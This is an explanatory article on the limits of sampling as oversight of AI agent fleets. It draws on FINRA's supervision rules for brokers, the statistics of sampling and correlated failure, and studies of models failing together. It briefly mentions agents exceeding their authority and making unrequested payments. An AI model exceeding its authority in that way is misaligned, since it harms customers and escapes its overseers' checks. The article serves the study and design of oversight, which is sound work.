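# Limits of sampling as oversight of AI agent fleets: shared failures, speed and volume

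## What is supervision by sampling, and how did brokers come to be supervised that way?

Supervision by sampling means examining part of what a group of workers does and relying on that part to judge all their work or keep it in order. Auditors and factory inspectors work this way. So do American securities firms, where a supervisor reads some of the brokers' emails, looks closely at some of their trades, and gives the rest a lighter check or none. Sampling is also an obvious candidate for overseeing AI agents, which are AI systems that plan and take actions with tools, without a person approving each step. One company can run thousands of agents at once on a single model, and its staff cannot read everything they do. Brokerage is a useful comparison because its rules are public, their history is on record, and the regulator that wrote them has begun to consider agents.

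### The rule for brokers

A broker-dealer is a firm that trades securities, such as shares and bonds, for its customers (as a broker) or for itself (as a dealer). The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) regulates most broker-dealers in the United States. It is a self-regulatory organisation, meaning a private body that writes rules for its own members and files them with a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The people who deal with customers are called registered representatives, or brokers in everyday speech. Their supervisors, who need an additional registration, are called principals.

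FINRA's *3110. Supervision*, the central text on supervision, requires each firm to maintain a system "reasonably designed to achieve compliance" with securities law and FINRA's own rules. This standard applies to the system's design, so a firm can miss a violation without breaking the rule. Paragraph (b)(2) calls for procedures under which a registered principal reviews all of the firm's transactions and documents the review in writing. Nobody at a large firm could do that in any depth, and Supplementary Material .05, a note attached to the rule, allows an exception. A firm need not review each transaction in detail if it has a reasonably designed risk-based system that lets it concentrate on the areas with the most numerous and most serious violations.

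Under risk-based review, supervisors closely examine some activity, chosen by expected risk, instead of all of it. FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 14-10* (2014), which introduced the present version of the rule, explains how firms can use software with set parameters to select transactions for further review. A principal must review those parameters and document the review, and remains responsible if a deficiency in the criteria leaves the system badly designed. This is not really random sampling, because a machine can check every trade crudely while a person studies the ones it selects.

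Random sampling belongs mainly to the other half of the rule, which covers letters, emails and internal messages. Here too a principal must do the review and record who read which message, on what date, and what the firm did about any significant problem. Opening a message does not count as reviewing it. FINRA also requires checks that give firms other ways to learn what an email sample missed. Firms must capture and respond to written customer complaints. They must inspect supervising offices every year and other branches at least every three years. With narrow exceptions, mostly for very small firms and very senior people, supervisors may not supervise their own activities or report to the people they oversee.

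### How email ended full review

Under the old rules of the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), FINRA's main predecessor, firms had to review all of their representatives' correspondence about soliciting or executing securities transactions, though they could do so after it was sent. The New York Stock Exchange required review before a letter was sent. Email made both rules hard to follow. In May 1996 the SEC urged the self-regulatory organisations to adapt, and NASD filed its proposal in April 1997.

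The SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; Notice of Filing of Proposed Rule Change* (1997) describes a NASD proposal under which firms would no longer have to review each item of correspondence and could use "reasonable sampling techniques, such as random spot-checking of e-mail logs". For sampling to work, NASD expected firms to read some of every representative's email, with emphasis on messages to and from customers, rather than draw a single random sample from the whole firm. It said some individuals might warrant review of everything they wrote. Firms that stopped reviewing all correspondence before use also had to train their staff in the procedures, document the training, and monitor whether people followed them. Nearly all of the 19 comment letters were favorable.

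The SEC approved the change on December 31, 1997. NASD's *Notice to Members 98-11* (1998) prints the new rule with the deletions marked, and much of the change was the removal of the word "all" before "correspondence." Principals no longer had to review all correspondence of the relevant kind, and each firm designed its own review procedures. The rule kept the word "all" before "transactions." NASD also told firms that they could not cut a broker's reviews to a minimum because the broker was well trained or experienced. After a short postponement, NASD moved to put most of the package into effect in April 1998, according to a notice in the Federal Register (1998).

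The argument for sampling was practical. Email was growing, customers and firms wanted to use it, and a requirement to read every message stood in the way. That was a reasonable argument, but it didn't rest on any measurement of what a sample misses.

Nine years later, FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 07-59* (2007) gave details of the method. It says that firms may review a "reasonable percentage" of their electronic messages and that regulation prescribes no minimum or fixed figure. A firm can set the percentage by branch, department, business unit or individual, and someone with a disciplinary history or under special supervision may warrant a higher one. The notice also describes lexicons, which are confidential lists of words and phrases that software searches for. In 2007 this software could not read encrypted attachments or text inside images, and a broker who guessed the trigger words could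 avoid them. A random sample does not depend on the broker's choice of words, so FINRA suggested that firms consider combining the two methods, with concentrated reviews of particular people when a complaint or an audit raised concerns.

FINRA is now considering the same change for another class of messages, partly because of AI. A principal must currently approve most retail communications (written material that goes to more than 25 retail customers within 30 days) before a firm uses them. FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 26-14* (2026), published in July, proposes to let firms decide by risk which categories need that approval. It cites the blurring of categories on social media and the "potential speed and volume of AI-generated communications". The conditions for firms that stop approving everything in advance repeat those of 1998 almost word for word: training, documentation of the training,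 and surveillance and follow-up. FINRA accepts that oversight of some communications may decrease but expects no material loss of investor protection. It plans to file the proposal with the SEC in the second quarter of 2027, according to its regulatory agenda of October 2026.

### Agents, fleets and sessions

The law firm Debevoise noted in *FINRA's 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) that FINRA's annual oversight report for 2026, released on December 9, 2025, was the first in the series to discuss the risks of AI agents. The report's *GenAI* chapter describes agents as systems that complete tasks autonomously on a user's behalf, planning, deciding and acting without predefined rules. A fleet is many such agents run by one organisation at the same time, usually on the same model.

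For AI agents, an action is one step that affects something outside the agent, such as a payment, a message or a change to a file. A session is the full record of one agent working on one task, and it may contain many actions. A useful session record includes the instructions the agent received, the text the model produced along the way, each tool call and its result, and the final output. FINRA suggests that firms may want to store logs of prompts and outputs and track which version of the model they used and when. The version matters because a reviewer can use it to find other sessions that ran on the same one.

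A fault is an action or session that a competent reviewer would judge a violation or a serious error. The sampling fraction is the share of all activity that somebody reviews. A firm that reads 50 of 10,000 sessions has a sampling fraction of 0.5%. Whether the firm counts sessions or actions matters, because a $4,000 payment to a supplier may look fine as a single action but turn out to be a fault once the reviewer sees that the customer had asked only for a quote. Reading whole sessions catches such faults but takes much longer, so the same staff hours cover a smaller fraction.

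FINRA says only that firms with agents may wish to consider how to monitor an agent's system access and data handling, where to put a human in the loop, how to track actions and decisions, and how to restrict what the agent can do. The chapter also lists risks, including agents that exceed their authority and multi-step reasoning that is hard to trace afterwards. The list does not include many agents failing at once for the same reason, which is arguably the largest difference between a fleet and a sales force.

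In a follow-up blog post in January 2026, *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, senior FINRA executive Greg Ruppert wrote that agents may lack "the transparency and predictability that traditional supervisory and governance practices assume". He described six types of agent that member firms are beginning to explore, ranging from those that converse with customers to those that execute trades. One type monitors trading for manipulation, so firms are considering agents as reviewers too. The post creates no new requirements. As of October, FINRA was still gathering views for guidance on AI tools after a roundtable in September. For now, a firm with a fleet of agents works under Rule 3110, much of which concerns the supervision of "associated persons".

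### Estimating how common faults are, and catching them

Sampling can be used to estimate how common faults are or to catch particular faults so that someone can stop or repair them. People who defend or attack sampling often have different uses in mind. A sample that is excellent for estimating how common faults are can be nearly useless for catching particular ones.

Suppose a fleet produces a million sessions in a month, 2% of them contain a fault, and reviewers read 1,000 sessions drawn at random. (Assume for simplicity that they recognise every fault they read.) They should find about 20. The usual margin of error, at 95% confidence, is

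$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.02 \times 0.98}{1000}} \approx 0.009,$$

so the firm learns that the month's fault rate was roughly between 1% and 3%, which is a decent answer for a modest amount of reading. But the month contained 20,000 faulty sessions, and about 19,980 of them went unread. Any one fault had a chance of 1 in 1,000 of coming before a reviewer.

If the fleet grows to ten million sessions and reviewers still read 1,000, the estimate is about as good as before, because its precision depends almost entirely on how many sessions they read. But the chance of catching a given fault falls to 1 in 10,000. In general, that chance is $f \times s$, where $f$ is the sampling fraction and $s$ is the probability that a reviewer who reads the faulty session recognises the fault. Careful reviewers raise $s$, but $s$ cannot exceed 1, so with purely random selection the share of faults a firm can expect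 to catch is at most $f$.

The two jobs also call for different ways of choosing what to read. For catching problems, targeting works much better than random selection, as FINRA's filing data illustrate. Firms must send certain retail communications to FINRA before first use, and its staff review every one. FINRA reports that 24% of the 4,501 such filings from 2023 to 2025 were noncompliant, or around 1,080. Of the 4,501, 1,295 came from firms in their first year, and 889 of those, about 69%, were noncompliant. A reviewer with time for only 1,295 filings who picked the new firms' would have caught about four-fifths of the noncompliant filings, while a random selection of the same size would have caught about 29%.

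The same selection would have produced a badly wrong estimate of the overall noncompliance rate. Anyone who took the new firms' filings as typical would have put the rate at 69% when it was 24%. The 2007 notice's suggestion that firms read more of the email of people with disciplinary histories creates the same problem. It should catch more bad emails, but their share of the reviewed emails will then overstate their share across the firm, unless someone reweights the results by how likely each email was to be picked. Firms can do this if they record those probabilities.

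### What the sampling of brokers takes for granted

The rules for brokers do not spell out the conditions under which sampling works, but three assumptions run through them.

Supervision by sampling assumes, among other things, that cases are mostly independent. A supervisor who finds a misleading email naturally suspects its author and reads more of that person's mail. Setting sampling percentages person by person, and watching people with disciplinary histories more closely, makes sense if faults belong to individuals. Data on misconduct is needed to tell how far brokers fit this assumption. Agents that share a model, and often instructions and tools as well, appear to fit it much less well. A fault in one session may recur in every session where the same situation comes up, and clean records for two such agents are not separate pieces of evidence.

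Sampling of this kind also depends on harm building slowly enough for a later review to matter. If a broker keeps misleading customers, each message is another chance to catch the problem, and a supervisor who finds one some weeks later can still stop the rest and perhaps compensate the customers. In the 2007 notice, FINRA tells firms to consider how far a review loses its usefulness as time passes, and suggests that retail firms may need to review more often than purely institutional ones. Even so, in 2025 FINRA's own staff took 15 business days on average to review communications filed after first use, and FINRA cites those review times as one reason to think the risk of harm from later filing is low. For automated trading, where an error can do damage before anyone looks, regulators already require controls that act before an order reaches the market. An agent that moves money or deletes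 files in seconds seems closer to automated trading than to a broker writing letters.

Finally, the reviewers have to be able to read a meaningful share of the messages. A broker can write only so many emails in a day, so a firm that hires more brokers can hire supervisors roughly in proportion and keep reviewing the same percentage. But an AI agent fleet's output can grow tenfold because someone bought more computing power, without the firm hiring any more reviewers. The 2007 guidance sets no minimum percentage that would stop the reviewed share from shrinking towards zero as output grew. The firm would have to decide for itself when the percentage was no longer reasonable, and defend that decision to an examiner.

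## How well does random sampling work for brokers?

Random sampling works well for estimating how common faults are among brokers. The usual formulas assume that faults are independent, meaning that a fault in one message doesn't change the chance of a fault in another. Broker misconduct doesn't quite fit this assumption, because it clusters by person, branch and firm. But the clustering within branches is fairly weak, and firms can predict some of the rest from brokers' public disciplinary records.

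### The error in a sampled rate

Suppose a compliance team draws $n$ messages at random from a large archive in which a fraction $p$ contain a fault. Give each message a score of 1 if it is faulty and 0 if it is not. Such a score has mean $p$ and variance $p(1-p)$. When the scores are independent, their variances add, so the number of faults in the sample has variance $np(1-p)$. The team divides that number by $n$ to get the sampled rate, which divides the variance by $n^2$ and leaves $p(1-p)/n$. The square root of this is the standard error, a measure of how far a sampled rate typically falls from the true one:

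$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

If the team reads 1,000 messages and finds faults in 10, the sampled rate is 1% and the standard error is $\sqrt{0.01 \times 0.99/1000} \approx 0.0031$, or 0.31 percentage points. The 95% margin of error is 1.96 times that, which gives a range of roughly 0.4% to 1.6%. This range relies on a bell-curve approximation, which is a little rough with only ten faults. The exact method gives about 0.5% to 1.8%. Because the error shrinks with the square root of $n$, the team would have to read 4,000 messages to halve it.

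The size of the archive does not appear in the formula, which is why the fleet in the earlier example could grow tenfold without spoiling the estimate. Strictly speaking, size matters a little. A team that never reads the same message twice learns slightly more from each draw, and the standard error shrinks by a factor of

$$\sqrt{\frac{N-n}{N-1}}$$

where $N$ is the number of messages in the archive. With 1,000 messages from an archive of 10,000, the factor is 0.95. With 1,000 from a million, it is 0.9995. The correction matters only when the team reads a large share of everything.

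### Finding one fault, or none

A compliance team may also want to know whether a sample is likely to turn up a problem at all. The chance that one message is clean is $1-p$, and the chance that $n$ independent messages are all clean is $(1-p)^n$. The chance of seeing at least one fault is therefore

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If 1% of messages are faulty, a team that reads a random sample of 1,000 is almost certain to see at least one faulty message. At a fault rate of 0.1% the chance is 63%, and at 0.01% it is under 10%. An archive of a million messages with a fault rate of 0.01% still contains 100 faulty ones, and more than nine in ten samples of 1,000 would miss them all.

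If the team finds nothing, the sampled rate is zero, and plugging zero into the formula gives a standard error of zero as well. That is absurd, since nobody should be certain of a zero rate after reading 1,000 messages out of a million. A better approach is to ask how high the true rate could be before a clean sample became surprising. Taking "surprising" to mean a chance of 5%, set $(1-p)^n = 0.05$ and take logarithms:

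$$n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$$

For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, so $p \approx 3/n$. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If a team finds no faults in $n$ independent cases, the 95% upper bound on the fault rate is about $3/n$. For 1,000 clean messages the bound is 0.3%, so an archive of a million could still contain 3,000 faulty ones.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, credits the formal version of this bound to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand and applies it to red-team evaluations, in which testers try to provoke harmful output from an AI model. Kaur calculates that a tester needs 299 roughly independent trials with no harmful output to rule out a harm rate of 1% at the 95% confidence level. Clean results are much weaker evidence about rarer harms. A clean run on 520 prompts is 0.77 times as likely at a harm rate of 0.1% as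 at 0.05%, so it gives the tester little reason to favor the lower rate.

Kaur also points out that the rate in these formulas depends on how the tester scores each trial, and the same is true of email review. If reviewers recognise only a share $s$ of the faults they read, the formulas describe the rate of recognised faults, and the bound on the real rate rises to about $3/(ns)$. A team that recognises half the faults it reads and finds none in 1,000 messages can rule out only rates above 0.6%.

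### Brokers who offend again

Adding the variances in the first derivation required independence. Researchers can test independence for brokers because FINRA publishes their disciplinary histories on a website called BrokerCheck. Egan, Matvos and Seru (2016), in *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct*, used these histories to follow about 1.2 million people who were registered as brokers at some time from 2005 to 2015. They call these people financial advisers, but their data cover all American brokers, including the many who were also investment advisers.

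BrokerCheck has 23 categories of disclosure, and many of them, such as personal bankruptcy, don't imply wrongdoing. Egan and colleagues counted six as misconduct. These cover customer disputes that ended in a settlement or award; final regulatory, criminal and civil cases; and departures from a firm after allegations. By this definition, about 7% of brokers had a misconduct record, and 0.6% had new misconduct recorded in a typical year. Most cases were more serious than clerical errors. The median settlement was $40,000, and common allegations included selling customers unsuitable investments and misrepresenting or omitting key facts.

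Misconduct is not spread randomly among brokers. Offenders stayed in the data for an average of 3.6 years after their first offence. If misconduct were random, at a rate of 0.6% a year, the chance of another offence in that time would be $1-(1-0.006)^{3.6}$, or about 2%. Among currently registered brokers with a record, 27% were repeat offenders. (The paper's abstract gives the share as roughly one third.)

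Past offenders were also about five times as likely as the average broker to offend in a given year. Egan and colleagues compared brokers at the same firm, in the same county and year, so this figure doesn't merely reflect offenders ending up at lax firms. An offender's chance of a new record fell slowly, from 11% in the year after an offence to about 4% five years after it and 1.5% nine years after it.

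A single scandal can produce disclosures over several years and so look like repeated offending. Egan and colleagues accept that this could inflate the figures for the first year or two, but it seems unlikely to explain a raised risk nine years later.

They also compare brokers with doctors. The rate of medical malpractice is roughly 1% a year, not far from the rate of broker misconduct, but malpractice eventually affects more than half of American doctors, while misconduct is confined to about 8% of currently registered brokers. Malpractice therefore looks much closer to the independent case, and a supervisor of doctors would learn less from a past claim than a supervisor of brokers learns from a past offence.

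### Firms and branches

Misconduct records also cluster by firm. Egan and colleagues found that in 2015 almost 20% of brokers at Oppenheimer & Co. had one, compared with about 3% at USAA Financial Advisors. The share was above 15% at some of the largest firms. Misconduct rates were nearly 40% higher at firms whose owners or executives had misconduct records themselves.

These differences persist partly because of who hires whom. About half of brokers who commit an offence leave their firm within a year, and 44% of those who leave find another job in the industry within a year. They tend to join firms that already employ more past offenders. Brokers with clean records also move in ways that maintain the differences. Using data from 2004 to 2019, Gelman and Shoham (2026) found in *Misconduct and Market Implications of Honest Advisers' Decisions* that 17.8% of these brokers left their firm after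 misconduct there, against 15.3% when there had been none. Those who left firms with a lot of misconduct generally went to firms with less.

None of this establishes that brokers corrupt each other. People in the same branch may behave alike because they chose to work together, or because they share a pay scheme and a boss. In *Is Fraud Contagious?*, Dimmock, Gerken and Graham (2018) used mergers to separate these explanations from the influence of co-workers.

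When two brokerages merge, they often combine their offices in cities where both have one. Suppose both have offices in Atlanta and Boston, and only the acquired firm's Atlanta office has a history of misconduct. After the merger, the buyer's Atlanta brokers work beside past offenders, while its Boston brokers work beside new colleagues with no such history. Both groups share an employer before and after the merger. If the Atlanta group then commits more misconduct than the Boston group, company-wide policy can't explain the difference. The firms' reasons for merging can't explain it either, unless they merged because of something about particular branches.

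Dimmock and colleagues found that brokers were 37% more likely to commit misconduct if their new co-workers had a history of it. *How One Bad Employee Can Corrupt a Whole Team* (Dimmock and Gerken, 2018), a magazine summary, reports that each case of misconduct led to an average of 0.59 additional cases.

A working-paper version, Dimmock, Gerken and Graham (2015), gives more detail on the 483 mergers behind the result. Among brokers with no recent offence who came from branches with little misconduct, 1.51% offended in the three years after a merger if their new colleagues had a low rate of past fraud, and 2.42% did if the rate was high. The paper also reports a placebo test that repeated the estimate 5,000 times, each time assigning brokers to random branches of the merged firm. The real estimate was more than seven standard deviations above the average placebo estimate. Controlling for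 supervisors with a history of fraud hardly changed the real estimate.

The working paper opens with Stratton Oakmont, a brokerage notorious for fraud. After it was expelled from the industry, many of its brokers moved to other firms, and their new co-workers soon began committing similar frauds. Unlike the mergers, this case can't separate the brokers' influence from other causes, but FINRA takes the pattern seriously enough to place additional requirements on firms that employ many people from disciplined firms.

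Branch misconduct also depends on the manager. *Supervisor Informal Authority and Employee Financial Misconduct* (Kowaleski, Sutherland and Vetter, 2020) followed supervisors as they moved between firms from 2007 to 2017 to estimate how much of the variation in branch misconduct was tied to the supervisor and how much to the firm. Supervisors explained 2.3 times as much as firms did in the main model, and about the same amount in the most cautious one. Accounting for the supervisor also weakened the link between a branch's past and current misconduct by more than two-thirds, which suggests that whether known offenders offend again depends a good deal on their supervisor.

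In *Empirical Investigation of the Causes and Effects of Misconduct*, Assadi (2018) studied about 10,000 brokers over four decades and found that lasting differences between individuals explained two to five times as much of the variation in misconduct as lasting differences between firms. That fits the high rate of repeat offending. But Assadi also found that unethical brokers tended to work at ethical firms, while Egan and colleagues report the opposite. Egan and colleagues' finding is probably more reliable, because their sample is far larger and they observed directly which firms hired past offenders.

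### Misconduct that never reaches the record

The studies by Egan and colleagues and by Dimmock and colleagues count only recorded misconduct. Dimmock and Gerken describe their measure as customer complaints in which the broker either paid a settlement of at least $10,000 or lost an arbitration. Egan and colleagues use a wider definition that includes action by regulators and employers, but somebody still had to notice the problem and pursue it. The true rate of misconduct must be higher than the recorded rate, but these data can't show by how much.

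Missing cases could make misconduct look either more or less clustered than it is. After catching one broker, a firm may look harder at that broker's older trades and nearby colleagues, which would exaggerate the clustering. But a branch whose customers rarely notice misconduct could have a serious problem with no recorded cases. Egan and colleagues found more recorded misconduct in counties with older and less educated populations. If people there are also less likely to complain, the real concentration is greater than it appears.

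The unit of measurement also differs. The researchers count brokers who acquired a record in a given year or over a few years, while a compliance team samples individual messages and trades. A broker with a record may have written thousands of harmless emails.

### Measuring the clusters

Statisticians measure this kind of clustering with the intraclass correlation, written $\rho$. It describes how much more alike two cases from the same group are than two cases from different groups. A value of 0 means no more alike, and 1 means identical. For faults, it is

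$$\rho = \frac{P(\text{both faulty}) - p^2}{p(1-p)}$$

where $P(\text{both faulty})$ is the chance that two cases picked from the same group are both faulty. If cases are independent, that chance is $p^2$, and $\rho$ is zero. Rearranging the formula gives a more intuitive version. If one case in a group is faulty, the chance that another one is faulty too is $p + \rho(1-p)$. With a misconduct rate of 1% and a $\rho$ of 0.02, this comes to about 3%. So a correlation that looks tiny means that an offender's colleague is three times as likely to offend as the average broker.

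To see how clustering affects a sample, return to the step where the variances add. When cases are correlated, the variance of a total also includes a term for every pair. A group of $m$ cases has $m$ variances of $p(1-p)$ and $m(m-1)$ pair terms of $\rho p(1-p)$, counting each pair in both orders. Together they make

$$mp(1-p)\left[1+(m-1)\rho\right]$$

The part in square brackets is the design effect, the factor by which grouping increases the variance of an estimate. Dividing the number of cases by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent cases that would give an equally precise estimate.

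Suppose inspectors pick 50 branches at random and check all 20 brokers at each, 1,000 in total, and that $\rho$ is 0.02, a value chosen for illustration. The design effect is $1 + 19 \times 0.02 = 1.38$, so the effective sample size is about 725. If the inspectors find misconduct by 1% of the brokers, the standard error is 0.37 percentage points, compared with 0.31 for a simple random sample of 1,000 brokers. The estimate is less precise but still usable.

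The loss comes from checking whole branches. If the inspectors drew 1,000 brokers at random from the whole of a very large firm, few would share a branch, and the formula for independent cases would be almost exactly right. The loss also grows with branch size. With the same $\rho$, checking everyone in branches of four gives a design effect of 1.06, while checking everyone in branches of 200 gives almost 5. Kowaleski and colleagues found that the average branch had 16.5 employees and the median branch only four.

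The 2015 working paper allows a rough check on the assumed $\rho$ of 0.02. In the three years before a merger, 1.14% of brokers committed fraud, but the figure was 2.04% among those with a co-worker who had done so. Putting these numbers into the rearranged formula gives a $\rho$ of about 0.009. The true value may be somewhat higher, because this calculation treats a branch with one offender the same as a branch with several. An assumption of 0.02 therefore seems about right, and perhaps a little cautious.

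The correlation within a single person's record is much stronger. Egan and colleagues' figures of 11% in the year after an offence and 0.6% in an ordinary year imply a $\rho$ of about 0.10 from one year to the next, though overlapping disclosures from one scandal may account for part of it. Nobody in this literature has measured the correlation between individual messages. If it were also 0.10, reading 50 messages from each of 20 brokers would give a design effect of 5.9, so the 1,000 messages would provide only as much information as about 170 independent ones. Reading one message from each of 1,000 brokers would largely avoid the problem. NASD's expectation in 1997 that firms would read some of every representative's email was therefore statistically sound, although NASD didn't present it in statistical terms.

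### Where independence holds, and where clustering helps

Treating misconduct as largely independent is reasonable for two brokers picked at random from a large firm and roughly reasonable for two in the same branch, but wrong for the same broker in successive years. Independence can also fail across the whole industry at once. Recorded misconduct rose industry-wide after the 2008 financial crisis, so even a carefully drawn sample from 2006 would have been a poor guide to 2009. In ordinary years, though, no single broker or branch makes up much of a large firm, a condition that agents running on one model may not meet.

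The clusters that do exist make misconduct easier to catch, because firms can identify many of them in advance. About 7% of brokers have a misconduct record, and they are five times as likely as average to offend, so they should account for roughly 36% of new misconduct. A firm that examined everything these brokers did might catch up to about a third of new cases. Examining a random 7% of brokers just as thoroughly would catch about 7%.

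A recent offence is an even stronger signal. In the merger data, the 1.14% of brokers who had committed fraud in the previous three years accounted for almost 10% of those who did so in the following three. Branch history helps much less. About a third of the brokers had worked alongside a recent offender, and they accounted for 46% of later offenders. A supervisor with limited time would do better to check individual records first, then branch history.

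This is good evidence for the risk-based part of FINRA's approach, including its suggestion that firms read more of the mail of people with disciplinary histories. But by the same arithmetic, nearly two-thirds of new misconduct comes from brokers with no record, and in the merger data about 90% of later offenders had no offence in the previous three years. A firm that read only the mail of known offenders would miss most new misconduct, so it also needs to review some of everyone else's mail at random.

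## How often do agents that run on one model fail together?

Agents that run on one model often fail together when they do the same task. In studies that run a task many times, the intraclass correlation between runs is mostly between 0.3 and 0.8. For brokers, the comparable figure was about 0.01 for two people in the same branch and 0.10 for one person from year to year. On unrelated tasks the correlation between agents should be much lower, but nobody seems to have published a measurement from a working fleet.

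Agents can share a failure in three ways. They may have the same weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model responds, so a weakness in one copy is in all of them and shows up wherever a certain kind of task does. They may also share a setup, such as instructions, tools, filters and updates that one team controls for the whole fleet. A bad instruction or update can affect every session from the moment it takes effect. Finally, one agent may pick up a fault by reading another's work, in which case the fault starts in a few sessions and spreads to more.

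### Why copies of one model differ

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. Two copies with identical weights and instructions can therefore choose different words, then different tools, and reach different results. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) lists other sources of variation, including ambiguous tasks, tool errors, unstable web services, and rules about retries and timeouts.

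How much this randomness separates the copies depends on the task. Let $p_i$ be the chance that a run of task $i$ ends in a fault, and let $p$ be the average of $p_i$ over all tasks. If nothing except the task links two runs, the chance that both are faulty is $p_i^2$, which averages $p^2 + \text{Var}(p_i)$ over all tasks. Putting this into the earlier definition of the intraclass correlation gives

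$$\rho = \frac{\text{Var}(p_i)}{p(1-p)}$$

$\rho$ measures how unevenly faults are spread over tasks. Suppose 2% of runs are faulty overall. If every task has a 2% chance of a fault, $\rho$ is 0, and the copies fail independently even though they share weights. If 2% of tasks fail every time and the rest never do, $\rho$ is 1. If 4% of tasks fail half the time and the rest never do, $\rho$ is about 0.49.

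A real fleet probably has both shared and independent faults. An agent that reads 03/04 as March 4 will misdate almost every British invoice with such a date, and its copies will do the same, so these errors are highly correlated. The same agent may also drop a line from a long spreadsheet in one run out of fifty, with no pattern that anyone can find, and the correlation between copies is low for these errors.

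Copies can also reach the same result in different ways. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) separates outcome consistency, whether an agent consistently succeeds or fails when it repeats a task, from trajectory consistency, whether it takes similar steps each time. Two agents might send the same wrong payment after different searches and checks. Someone who compared only their steps could mistake one shared fault for two unrelated ones.

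### Repeated runs of the same task

Mustahsan and colleagues measured $\rho$ directly by running agents up to 64 times on each question. They used two benchmarks: GAIA, where questions call for reasoning and tools, and FRAMES, where an agent must combine facts from several documents. The correlation ranged from 0.30 to 0.77 on GAIA and from 0.50 to 0.71 on FRAMES, depending on the model and the difficulty. (It has the same value for successes as for failures.)

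The lowest correlation came from GPT-4o with web search on GAIA's 26 hardest questions, where it got 6.6% right. GPT-5 with search got 44% right on the same questions, and its correlation was 0.63. GPT-5 was also more consistent than GPT-4o on the easier levels. This compares only two models, but it suggests that better models won't necessarily fail more independently. Copies of a better model may fail less often, with their failures concentrated on particular tasks.

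A larger dataset comes from METR, a nonprofit that measures the length of tasks that AI systems can complete. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed repeated attempts by 26 AI systems at 228 software tasks. They calculated that if attempts were independent, given the system's ability and the time a human needs for the task, all of a system's attempts at a task would have the same result about 60% of the time. The observed figure was 83%. The 60% already accounts for task length, so other differences between tasks must also affect how hard they are for a given system.

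Repeated runs of recent models also tend to fail on the same tasks. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026), seven models each attempted 100 programming tasks five times. Claude Opus 5.5 earned full credit on 26.6% of its runs. If those runs had been independent and the tasks equally hard, all five runs would have fallen short of full credit on about 21 tasks and earned it on almost none. In fact, all five fell short on 53 tasks and earned full credit on 9. For GPT-6 Astra, all five runs fell short on 64 tasks, compared with 26 expected under the same assumptions, and earned full credit on 15.

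These counts allow a rough estimate of $\rho$. If the chance of full credit varies across tasks according to a beta distribution, a common assumption for data of this kind, a $\rho$ of about 0.5 reproduces both of Opus's counts, and about 0.7 comes close to both of Astra's. But Vrdoljak and colleagues chose the tasks for their difficulty, and missing full credit covers much more than committing a fault. Failures in routine work might be rarer and cluster more or less than these.

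One of their tasks shows how a model's good average can conceal a weakness shared by all the agents that run on it. On a task about cancelling jobs in a program called Asynq, Opus, the highest-scoring model overall, scored zero on all five runs, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which came sixth of seven overall, averaged 76%. If a company had picked Opus for its fleet because of its overall score, its agents would probably have failed at this task in nearly every session.

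All these studies gave the same task to every run, whereas agents in a fleet mostly work on different tasks. Suppose two sessions picked at random face the same situation with probability $q$, and sessions in different situations are independent. The correlation across the whole fleet is then roughly $q\rho$. If $q$ is 5% and $\rho$ is 0.6, the correlation is about 0.03, not far above the figure for brokers in one branch. A fleet that only processes refunds would have a much higher $q$. The correlation therefore depends heavily on how repetitive the fleet's work is, which benchmarks can't measure.

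### Failures that different models share

Concern about many decisions resting on one system predates AI agents. In a 2021 paper, Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan analysed how algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers use the same algorithm, affects social welfare. In 2022, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues studied whether shared components lead different systems to reject the same people. The Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* applies the idea to agents and warns that one unusual case could make every agent built on the same model fail at once. It adds that such a failure can look like agreement, since each agent gives the same confident answer.

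Most of the data on monoculture come from comparing different models, not copies of one model. The largest study, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), used answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards that together covered more than 350 models. For each pair of models, it measured how often they picked the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

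On the Helm leaderboard, which covered 71 models and 14,042 questions, when two models both answered a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Each question had three wrong options, so random picks among them would agree 33% of the time. On the HuggingFace leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

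Models from the same developer agreed more, and so did models with the same basic architecture. Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models made more similar errors, even after accounting for developer and architecture. A company that uses two of the best models from different developers may therefore get less variety than it expects.

They also simulated a job market in which each firm used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. With 20 firms, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the firms had ranked applicants at random, it would have been $0.75^{20}$, or about 0.3%. Some of those applicants were presumably so weak that any sensible firm would have turned them down, so shared mistakes don't explain the whole difference.

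Comparing models in pairs shows only part of the problem, because a fleet's owner also needs to know how often all of them fail at once. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured this for 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 were wrong on the same 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems, or 5.2% (95% interval 3.0% to 8.1%). A standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted only 2.3%.

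The prediction fell short because pairwise correlations don't determine how often a whole group fails. Suppose three models are each wrong half the time and no pair is correlated. All three could still be wrong together on a quarter of the questions, or on none, depending on how the errors line up. Chen illustrates the danger with a simple model. On a share $\pi$ of questions, all $m$ models fail together. On the rest, each fails independently with probability $a$. The chance that all of them fail is

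$$\beta = \pi + (1-\pi)a^m$$

With ten models, an $a$ of 20% and a $\pi$ of 2%, the second term is about one in ten million, and $\beta$ is 2%. Adding models can't lower $\beta$ below that. In a fleet of copies, $\pi$ would stand for the share of situations that the model always gets wrong, and adding copies wouldn't reduce it either.

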